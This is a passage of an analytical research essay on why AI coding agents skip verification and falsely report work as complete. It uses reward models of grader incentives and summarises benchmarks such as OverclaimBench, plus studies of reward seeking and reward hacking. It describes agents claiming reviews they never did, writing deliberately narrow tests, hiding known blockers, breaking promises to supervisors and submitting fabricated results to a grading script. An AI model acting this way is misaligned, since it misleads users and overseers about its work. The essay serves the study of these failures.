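Suppose an agent follows one of four policies on every task. It can skip the check and report that the work is done. It can run a weak test, which finds no faults and only adds a pass to the transcript. It can run a real test, fix what it can and hide the remaining faults. Or it can do the same but disclose the remaining faults.

The table uses the same figures as the earlier comparison of three graders. Half of the work is sound, a real test finds 60% of faults, and the agent repairs half of the faults found. The miss rate is 0.1 for the grader that tests the final state and 0.9 for the other two. An admitted fault again earns 0.2 from the graders that read the report or the transcript. A weak test lowers the reward by 0.01, compared with 0.03 for a real one. The grader that reads the transcript gives no reward if the report hides a failure shown in the transcript.

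| What the grader does | No check | Weak test | Check and conceal | Check and disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the final state | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Tests the final state and pays 0.3 for an admitted fault | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| Reads the report | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.935 | 0.83 |
| Reads the report, with no deduction for tests | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.86 |
| Reads the transcript | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
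| Reads the transcript and deducts 0.2 if it contains no test | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Each policy scores best under at least one of these graders. A grader that tests the final state rewards the agent for running a real test, but gives it no reason to admit what it could not repair, because the report doesn't affect the score. A small reward for admissions is enough to give it a reason. A grader that reads the transcript gives concealment the lowest score, as a developer would want, but still gives the highest score to skipping the check.

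The policies differ in how far a user can trust the agent's claim to have completed a task. If the agent skips the check or runs the weak test, half of its claims are true. If it checks and conceals the result, 65% are true, because it has repaired some of the faults. If it checks and discloses the result, 76% are true, because it no longer claims success in the 15% of tasks where it finds a fault it cannot repair.

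### Penalising known falsehoods

A developer who catches agents hiding failures might decide to penalise every completion claim that the agent knew to be false. Take the grader that reads the report and makes no deduction for tests, where concealment is the best policy. The agent hides a fault in 15% of tasks, so a penalty of k lowers its expected reward to

0.965 − 0.15k.

Skipping the check still earns 0.95, because an agent that has not looked does not know that its claim is false. Once k is larger than 0.1, skipping earns more than concealing. Disclosure earns 0.86 whatever the penalty is, so no penalty of this kind can make it the best policy.

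The agent therefore skips the check, so it no longer finds faults to hide or repair. The share of sound work falls from 65% to 50%, and the share of completion claims that are false rises from 35% to 50%, even though the agent no longer lies deliberately. With these figures, checking and disclosing earns more reward than skipping only if the agent repairs more than 87.5% of the faults it finds.

Better lie detection would not solve this, because an agent that never ran the test does not know whether its work would fail. A probe like the one that still separated the two kinds of puzzle in collapsed models can detect only information that the model has. Penalising every false completion claim, whether or not the agent knew it was false, would remove the advantage of not checking. But the grader would then have to find the faults that the agent had not looked for.

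A penalty for known falsehoods deters some claims by agents that skip the check. An agent that writes that all the tests passed can be penalised if its transcript shows it ran none. But if it writes only that the feature is complete, it may be wrong without knowing it, so the penalty favours vague claims over specific ones.

### Why a judge that likes tests gets weak ones

A judge that can see a missing check can also deduct reward for it. In the last row of the table, a deduction of 0.2 makes a real test with disclosure better than no test, by 0.83 to 0.75. But the weak test earns 0.94. Both tests avoid the deduction, so increasing it has no effect on the choice between them. If c_w is the amount that a weak test takes off the reward, an agent that discloses gains by running the real test instead only if

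(1 − q)d[ρ + (1 − ρ)x − m] > c − c_w.

This condition is nearly the same as the one for running a check rather than none. With the figures above, it holds only if the miss rate falls from 0.9 to below about 0.53, or if an admitted fault earns more than 0.93, which is more than a false claim earns on average. To favour the real test in other ways, the judge would have to assess how much each test covers.

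When the judge reads only the report, the agent can skip even the weak test, write that the tests passed, and still get whatever reward the judge gives for testing.

In research on MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, one agent learned to write weak tests, as Fu describes in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. The agent had to write a test and then write code that passed it. It learned to write a test that was correct but covered almost none of the problem, such as one checking that an empty input list produced an empty output list. It then wrote a function that always returned an empty list. The code passed the agent's own test but rarely passed tests the agent had not seen.

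The weak test did more harm here than in the table. The table assumes that the work is equally good under every policy, but this agent wrote an easy test first and so also left itself less work to do.

Fu reported similar behaviour in 2026, after training and evaluating large coding agents with reinforcement learning. The agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests, and stopped as soon as those passed. They left edge cases uncovered and did not meet the real requirement. On office-style tasks, they guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, handed over something that barely met it.

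Fu distinguishes this from the usual forms of reward hacking because the agents did not alter existing tests, write expected answers into the code or tamper with the reward. Monitoring software that looks for cheating would therefore not flag it. Forcing the agent to continue in a loop helped a lot, as did better training examples, but the behaviour tended to get worse in larger and more capable models. This is one practitioner's account, and Fu does not report how often the behaviour occurred.

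An agent that can guess the grader's tests has a reason to write narrow ones, even if it has no reason to avoid bad news. Suppose a grader runs a few shallow tests on the finished work and catches only 30% of faults. A narrow test modelled on the grader's finds those same faults, and the agent repairs half of the faults it finds. With the same deductions for tests as before, the rewards are 0.85 for no check, 0.915 for the narrow test and 0.895 for a thorough test that finds another 30% of the faults. The grader would have missed the additional faults anyway, so finding them adds nothing to the reward. But the user would get sound work 65% of the time with the thorough test and 57.5% with the narrow one.

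A test modelled on the grader's will sometimes fail and give the agent something to fix, but a test written to avoid finding problems should almost never fail. Recording how often agents' own tests fail, and what the agents do next, would help to separate these two reasons for weak testing. Neither Greenblatt nor Fu reports this.

Fu attributes the behaviour to what OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call reward seeking, in which a model forms a picture of how its grader scores and adjusts its behaviour to fit. OpenAI and Apollo studied a model during reinforcement learning on coding, without safety training. As training went on, its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Such an agent might conceal a fault unless it expects credit for disclosing it.

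### OverclaimBench

Tosato built OverclaimBench, released in September 2026, to compare the files agents say they have reviewed with the files they opened. Each of its five tasks requires a one-page brief on a collection of files that contains planted defects.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full payment-card numbers |
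| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models used their own companies' command-line software, and the four open-weight models used Claude Code. The prompts were neutral and asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. Every collection fitted into the context window of each proprietary model, so those models did not leave files out for lack of room.

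The measure of coverage was generous, since it counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of covered and uncovered files, and decided whether the agent had claimed a full review.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
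|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left a gap and claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Left a gap and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |

The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with a claim of full coverage and 27.5% with no mention of the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 made 36 explicit false claims and never just omitted the gap, whereas Grok-4.6 made 8 false claims and omitted the gap in 54 runs, so a penalty for explicit falsehoods alone would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

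Agents falsely claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they had read less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they had read nearly all of it. Even among the complete runs, 17.8% covered fewer than half of the lines.

Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as complete runs. This ratio does not isolate the effect of unread files, because it pools tasks of different difficulty. Reading the relevant lines clearly mattered, though. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs that admitted a gap at least told their users that the review was incomplete, but these runs missed the most defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

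In a further 1,200 runs, Tosato required or forbade six of the models to delegate work to subagents, additional agents that the main agent directs. Requiring delegation raised the average share of files covered from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. As a share of all runs, misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

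A main agent may not have exact information about what its subagents have read. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Some of the false reports made when an agent delegates work may therefore come from the main agent failing to check what a subagent reported.

Tosato also examined why agents sometimes read a defective passage and failed to report it. In some runs with a single faulty proof, the agent restated the incorrect step in its correct form, without noting the change, and approved the proof. It wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The models may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version they were given. If so, the agent would be reporting a check it believed it had made,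 and none of the four policies describes that case.

The rates probably do not apply to ordinary tasks. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined most of the tasks by testing Claude Opus on them.

### What the unread files leave unexplained

OverclaimBench shows that agents skipped work and reported it as done. The evidence is strong because it depends on whether a line from the file appeared in the agent's context, not on a judgment about the quality of the work.

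The study does not establish why the agents left the files unread. Tosato offers two possible explanations. Graders in training may have rewarded convincing summaries of work that agents had not done. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished between doing the work and claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. The study did not test either explanation or measure the models before reinforcement learning.

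The tasks also differ from the case in the checking argument because the agent is reviewing somebody else's work. Reporting a fault in that work is a success, so an aversion to finding its own mistakes gives the agent little reason to skip a file. A more natural explanation is that it skips files to save effort.

The self-verification missing from these runs was comparing the files the agent had opened with the files it had to review. An agent can do this with a short command. If it finds files it has not opened, it has to read them or admit that it has not, and either may lower its reward. Training rewards could therefore discourage this check, but OverclaimBench did not record how often agents made it.

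OpenAI reported that it reduced false claims from its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the three later GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were still misleading. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped partway through a long task.

### Complaints in real coding sessions

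In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions of ordinary use from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find candidate episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

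Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could involve more than one problem. In 27.56% of the episodes with a false self-report, the agent had also violated a constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a requirement when it visibly had not.

The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which developers objected, not of all sessions, so it does not measure how often agents misreport their work. The true rate could be higher or lower than a count of these episodes suggests. The log contains no complaint when a developer believed a false report or quietly dealt with it.

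False self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent per user message, so the share may have grown only because other problems declined faster. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line agents separately, the share rose in both groups, but neither rise was statistically significant.

An agent can falsely report success in three ways. It may express certainty about something it never checked, such as whether a page it has not opened displays correctly. It may see an error and leave it out of its report, as in Greenblatt's example of the failed setup script. Or it may claim work it never did, such as running a test.

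Tang and colleagues put all such reports into one category. In some of their examples, agents said an interface feature worked, and the developer replied at once that it still failed. In others, agents claimed that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, and the next message showed that they had not. Without the record of what the agent ran and saw, we can't tell whether it was sure without good reason, hid an error or made up the result.

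The logs often lack that record. The language model that labelled the episodes could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the false self-reports. The procedure for finding episodes also cut the middle out of long agent turns, which might have removed the output of a failed test.

The difference matters because running a test might correct an agent that is sure of its work without having checked it, but it wouldn't correct one that has already seen errors and leaves them out of its report.

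### Obstacles that agents knew about

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models released in November 2026 scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses such behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

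In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays the system card's summary, which describes these as known obstacles. If the agents knew about them, the omissions are closer to concealment than to a missing check. The agents ran into the obstacles while working and did not have to test anything to find them, so the result does not show whether the models would look for less obvious faults.

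Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, so the problem is at least partly their default behaviour. The tests may also underestimate the problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising evaluations, and a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than it does in ordinary work.

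### Telling the policies apart

Of the four policies, the evidence is strongest for skipping a check while claiming completion, at least if comparing the files opened with the files assigned counts as a check. Disclosure also occurs. Agents admitted the gap in 152 of the OverclaimBench runs, though they were admitting to unfinished work and not to faults that a test had exposed. The GPT-6.2 results are evidence of concealment. The false successes in customer-service tasks are less clear, because an agent may claim to have processed a refund without knowing that the database doesn't show it. The evidence for weak tests is mainly individual accounts and the MONA example.

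Someone who reads only an agent's final report cannot tell whether the agent skipped a check or ran it and hid the result. They can usually tell from the transcript, because a failed test would appear there. But even a full transcript may not show whether an agent wrote a weak test to be sure of passing or because it didn't know how to write a better one.

An agent might write narrow tests because it has poor judgment about testing or because it is avoiding bad news. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having the same agent test its own code and matching code that it believes somebody else wrote. If it tested the other code thoroughly and its own narrowly, lack of skill could not be the explanation. If both sets of tests were equally narrow, poor judgment would be more likely than avoidance.

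A similar experiment could examine why agents skip tests. The software around the agent could run an end-to-end test automatically and show the agent the result before it reports. If the test fails and the agent had skipped it only to save effort, the agent should then fix the fault or disclose it, provided that doing so takes little work. If it instead leaves the failure out of its report, it has moved from not looking to concealment, and making tests easier to run would not be enough to correct that behavior.

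## Other explanations for unchecked work reported as done

Agents may report unchecked work as done even if training never penalised them for finding faults. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described one case to Fortune magazine. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files and asked it to review each one, flag problems and fix what it could. The agent reported all 80 as done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11.

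*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports two explanations for such behaviour. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, says human raters favoured long answers, so developers later pushed models to be concise to control costs. A model pushed too far does less than the user asked. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio also blames pressure to save computing power, as well as reward hacking, in which a model takes the easiest route to a high score despite its instructions. Neither explanation requires an agent to lose reward for discovering a mistake.

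Transcripts often don't show why an agent made a false self-report, as with nearly half of those that Tang and colleagues collected. In one of these, a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including running the code, but the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column. The agent may have run a test that never used the column, misread the result of a test that did, or run nothing.

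### Checks that miss visible faults

An agent may check its work and miss the errors. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied almost always checked their first complete solutions, but the checks missed nearly two fifths of the faulty ones.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents that control robot arms. It tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks such as finding a fake coin with a balance. Reaching the goal did not end an attempt, so the agent had to decide when it had finished. A separate program then scored the attempt from the physical record. Claude Code declared success in 82.1% of the attempts it failed, and Codex in 70.9%.

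Many of these failures were visible in camera frames the agents had already received. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the last of these frames. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model without the history of the attempt, so the model could recognise many of the failures when asked directly. Greenblatt's agents also often admitted that a task was unfinished as soon as he asked.

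Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims of success without a further observation, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. An aversion to finding faults could explain why the agents did not look again, but it does not easily explain why an agent overlooks a failure in a picture it has already received.

Agents can also be lenient about other agents' work. In an engineering post on building whole applications, Anthropic describes a setup in which one agent wrote the program and another clicked through it as a user would. In early runs, the testing agent found real faults, persuaded itself that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The testing agent was judging another agent's program, so a penalty for exposing its own mistakes does not obviously explain its leniency.

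If agents mainly fail to recognise faults, clearer test results should lead to more repairs and admissions without reducing the number of tests. If graders penalise discovery, clearer results could make the problem worse during training, because a judge would be less likely to overlook a plain failure. Bai and colleagues tested something close to the first prediction by telling agents when an individual grasp or placement had failed. Agents still claimed success in 13 of 16 failed attempts, compared with 14 of 16 without this feedback. The sample is tiny, and a task can fail even when every grasp succeeds.

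### Reports that copy a human form

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, where a sentence such as "I've tested this and it works" usually comes after a test. A model could learn to end its work with that sentence without learning that the test has to come first.

*RUIBench* measured claims about a physical scene, but agents also describe things they have not looked at. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent making a travel booking had instructions to take a snapshot of the page. It clicked, waited and wrote, "Perfect! I can see the reservation details page", without taking one. It then put two events in a real calendar, with flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The agent wrote what a person who could see the page would have written, and it had no bad result to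 hide.

Other evidence suggests that the wording of an agent's report can be independent of the work it did. Advani found that agents in customer-service tasks used confident language whether or not their actions had succeeded. In OverclaimBench, false claims of a complete review hardly depended on how much the agent had read.

Imitated prose cannot explain every false claim. The AppWorld agents in Advani's study reported their results with a one-word database entry, not prose, and still usually marked their failures as successes. Imitation also explains the report better than the missing test, because a model that copied a careful programmer's whole working session would copy the testing too. Training text may contain many more finished reports than records of the work behind them, but this is a guess, since companies do not publish that data.

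If agents make confident false reports only because they are following a familiar form, such reports should be common before reinforcement learning starts and should depend on the form of the report. A developer could test this by replacing the closing message with a table and asking the agent to enter the command and output behind each claim. An agent that had only been following a familiar form should then make fewer false claims, while one that had learned to avoid visible failures would have a reason to fill the table with easy tests.

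### Claims and work that training never separated

A reinforcement learning agent once learned to run to the right through video game levels instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of each level, so both goals led to the same actions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the definition by Langosco and colleagues (2022), in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. This can happen even when the training reward was correct.

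Something similar could happen with completion claims, as Tosato suggested when discussing the unread files in OverclaimBench. Suppose an agent trains on reviews of five files. Reading that many takes little effort, so it reads them all and truthfully says so. It gets the same reward whether it has learned to read every file and report that, or to read a few files and report that it read every one it was given. With 240 files, an agent that had learned the second behaviour would read only a few and claim to have read them all, even though it never made a false claim in training and so was never rewarded for one.

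To show that a failure is goal misgeneralisation, researchers have to rule out simple incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by sorting game levels into two groups. In the first, the same behaviour serves both the intended goal and a suspected substitute, called the proxy goal. In the second, the two goals conflict. An agent that has misgeneralised should score well in the first group, but in the second it should score badly on the intended goal and well on the proxy, even though the proxy was never used as a reward.

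For a coding agent, the first group would be short tasks that it finishes and reports accurately. The second would be long tasks on which it can write a convincing report without doing all the work. Researchers would score the report and the work separately. A misgeneralising agent would keep producing good reports as the work became less complete. An agent that lacked the ability to do the long tasks would probably do worse at both.

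The evidence is mixed. As this explanation predicts, Tosato's team found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false reports. In Advani's study, though, false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. This counts against the explanation, because easy tasks should be most like training. But attempts at easy tasks seldom fail, so the failures may be unusual.

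Short tasks can also distinguish this explanation from a penalty on discovery. If training penalised failed tests, agents should avoid tests that might fail, even when the work is short and the tests take little effort to run. If agents misgeneralised from easy tasks, they should check short tasks normally.

### Running out of room

An agent's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. An agent that expects to fill the window may stop working before it has tested anything. Having attempts cut off during training could teach an agent this habit, but it may also hurry because of how it judges its remaining space during use.

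Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up work prematurely as it approached its own estimate of its context limit, a behaviour developers call "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation did not fix the problem, so the company's engineers cleared the context window and handed the work to a new agent. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at the AI company Cognition saw the same model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of space left.

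Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that this kind of rushing was gone when the company ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same software. Greenblatt found end-to-end tests missing from Opus 4.5's work too, so rushing of this kind probably does not explain what he observed.

Agents showing anxiety about running out of context do not always falsely claim to have finished. *Lost in Context* (2026) found that models with this "context anxiety" overestimated the tokens they would need by about 24% and gave up, openly declaring problems unsolvable. Models that attempted the problems underestimated by 19%, so they might run out of tokens before testing their work.

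A full context can reduce checking in another way. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid robot working near a person. When the software kept only the recent part of the conversation, Claude neglected an average of 0.2 sensor checks per session in one phase of the test, down from 9.0. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 18.4 to 28.8 because the software had deleted the early turns that established the routine of checking every sensor. The deleted text also included attempts to mislead the robot, so their removal, rather than the extra room, may explain Claude's improvement.

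Models may have learned to save context in general. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let models decide when to compress their own history. Unless told to wait, Claude Opus typically first compressed its history after using only 16% of a 128,000-token budget. The paper attributes such early compression to training that keeps context short. However, a model can compress its history and still continue the task, and doing this well should leave more room for tests.

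Other agents stop early even when they have enough tokens and context space to continue. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a budget of 5 million tokens and a workload of millions of cases. It concluded that there were only 49, answered those and marked the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left. In OverclaimBench, the proprietary models that skipped files had context windows large enough to hold them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that frontier models more often made the opposite mistake of continuing with tasks that were unlikely to succeed.

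The software around a model can also cause it to rush its work. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes in its products. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The company had also added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words, and this combined with other prompt changes to reduce code quality. In one evaluation, the prompt change lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

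Anthropic had not retrained the models, so behaviour that seems to come from training can come from a setting instead. These changes to settings could have affected some reports about Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, but none affected Opus 4.5.

If agents skip tests because they are short of room or time, they should drop tests near the end of long attempts, starting with the longest, and resume them when developers raise the limit or correct the agent's estimate of what remains. An agent trained to avoid finding faults would, even then, skip the tests that were likely to fail.

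### A guess about the grader

Reward seeking, which Fu blamed for weak tests, can affect what an agent does even if its guess about the grader is wrong or nobody is grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a version of OpenAI's o3 partway through reinforcement learning. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model explicitly set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader.

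A model that tries to satisfy its users behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader whenever the same behavior would satisfy both. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs by training copies of o3 on thousands of synthetic documents. A language model wrote these documents, which included news articles and internal memos, as though certain claims were true.

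One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy had to learn both preferences because, in early trials with only one, models often attributed it to everyone else too. Højmark and colleagues did not state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

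The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by using a particular file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the promise was broken, for two checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training).

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
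|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. It apparently already behaved as if completion was what counted, and learning that the grader preferred honesty changed its behavior. In a second task, which rewarded falsifying regulatory reports, the implanted belief again made little difference to the early checkpoint but a large difference to the late one.

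The late checkpoint might have been better at absorbing documents of any kind. As a control, Højmark and colleagues implanted opposing preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They paired the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law, and paired those three with one another. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while the pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

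They also tested the method on models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right one, although its results slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations of the model trained to please users. They then tested two Redwood Research models whose training had taught them to cheat on coding tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

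Another possible objection is that the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning. The grader's influence still grew when the researchers counted only attempts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. However, on ten of the evaluations, this restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts.

The study followed one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks and without safety training. It also did not count how often the model ran tests. Breaking a promise and running a test are different choices, one about honesty and the other about gathering evidence, and a model could respond to the grader in only one of them.

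Researchers could use the same method to study checking. One copy of the agent would read that graders mark down any attempt with a failed test, and another would read that graders reward thorough testing. If agents act on a guess about the grader, the two copies should run different numbers of tests even with no change in the actual reward. A habit acquired from past penalties could persist whichever documents the agent read.

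### Reinforcement learning and cheating

The penalty on discovery and a learned guess about the grader would both be poor explanations if reinforcement learning had no effect on such behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Both models attempted multi-step programming and data tasks that could be solved honestly or with shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers.

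V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was 11.7 to 15.1 points higher in each of the four task families. The later training of the two models differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning, so Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association. The examples V3 was trained on may have taught it restraint that R1-Zero never learned. Comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google point in the same direction, but they involve even more differences.

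Cheating is only indirect evidence about checking. Thaman counts six kinds of exploit, and skipping a required verification step is one example of one kind, which also covers forged completion markers and invented intermediate files. The overall rate therefore does not measure how often agents skip required checks, let alone optional ones.

An agent can also investigate carefully in order to cheat. In one run, R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a prediction model. It read the script that would inspect its submission and worked out that the script never opened the model file. It then handed in invented accuracy figures and an empty file.

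R1-Zero also wrote words such as "wait" more often as it trained. If those words reflected real checking, the same training run could have increased both checking and cheating. A penalty for faults that a judge saw in a transcript cannot explain the model's higher rate of cheating, because its rewards ignored the content of its reasoning.

One of Thaman's results does involve verification. When agents had to complete tasks in a chain, exploits rose sharply once the chain reached five steps. In every task family, the fifth step is the first that Thaman's software grades against data or conditions the agent cannot access, so the agent cannot fully test its own result. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can no longer verify their work. Such an agent skips a check because it has no good check to run. However, the longer chains were also harder in other ways, which may have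 contributed to the rise.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could train two copies of an agent and vary only whether the grader sees the results of the agent's tests. Both copies would do the same tasks and could run the same test before submitting, which would take the same effort, find the same faults and leave the same chance to fix them. The grader would receive the finished work and a standard line saying that it was complete, and for one copy it would also receive the test log. The researchers would keep the agents' own reports for analysis but not show them to the grader, because an honest report would reveal the test results even when the log was hidden.

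Suppose half of the work is sound, the test finds 60% of faults, the agent repairs half of those, and running the test takes 0.01 off the reward. Suppose also that the judge misses 70% of the faults nobody has exposed and gives nothing for a failure it can see. With the log hidden, the test is worth

0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.7) − 0.01 = +0.035.

With the log visible, it is worth

0.3 × (0.5 − 0.7) − 0.01 = −0.07.

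The judge should be an ordinary language model with the kind of instructions developers use. If the researchers instead wrote a rule that deducted points for every failed test, a drop in testing would mostly show that reinforcement learning works. A real judge might also give extra credit for a visible pass. The copy with the visible log could then learn to test more, and the claim that training discourages checking would be wrong for that judge.

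The table gives what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Number of tests during training | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The grader penalises discovery | Falls when the log is visible, but not when it is hidden | Tests that are likely to fail disappear first |
| The agent does not recognise faults | Similar for both copies | False claims follow tests whose output showed the fault |
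| The agent imitates human reports | Similar for both copies | Confident false reports are common before training |
| The agent misgeneralises from easy tasks | Similar for both copies | False claims become common when the tasks get longer |
| The agent is short of room or time | Similar for both copies | Tests return when the limits are raised |
| The agent guesses what the grader wants | Follows what the agent believes about the log | Testing changes with the belief, before any new training |

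To test the explanation in the last row, the researchers could tell some copies of the agent the opposite of the truth about the log. If the agents' testing matched what they had been told, their beliefs would be the cause. If it gradually shifted to match the true arrangement, the agents would be learning from the reward itself.

The study by Højmark and colleagues comes close to this last test, but it measured broken promises and falsified reports. In the bluffing experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov, the rewards did change, but the models had no test to run.

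Several explanations may apply to the same agent. It might underestimate a long task, run low on tokens, skip the end-to-end test and end its report with the usual confident sentence. If a grader accepted the work, training would reinforce the whole sequence. With a larger token budget, the agent might run the test, but if it also tended to misread the output, it would still report faulty work as done.

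## Grading designs that pay agents to check

When the reward itself discourages checking, developers can change what the grader rewards. A different reward may not help much if the agent fails to check because it misreads the evidence or reaches a length limit. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the similar problem of how to give a hired inspector or forecaster a reason to investigate before reporting.

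### Paying an expert to look

*Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987) analyses an owner who hires an expert to gather information. The owner cannot see whether the expert looked or what the expert found, so the pay has to encourage both looking and honest reporting. Pay that depends only on the report cannot encourage both. If reporting "sound" earns more than reporting "faulty", the expert always reports "sound", and if both earn the same, the expert has no reason to look. The owner therefore has to base pay on a comparison of the report with what turns out to be true.

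Suppose a client hires an inspector to assess work that is sound with probability 0.7. The inspector earns a for saying "sound" about sound work, b for saying "faulty" about faulty work, and nothing for a wrong verdict. Looking costs the inspector k and reveals the truth. The inspector can expect

- 0.7a from saying "sound" without looking,
- 0.3b from saying "faulty" without looking,
- 0.7a + 0.3b − k from looking first.

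Looking earns the inspector more than either guess only if 0.3b > k and 0.7a > k. If every correct verdict earns 1, the inspector will look as long as k, the penalty for looking, is less than 0.3.

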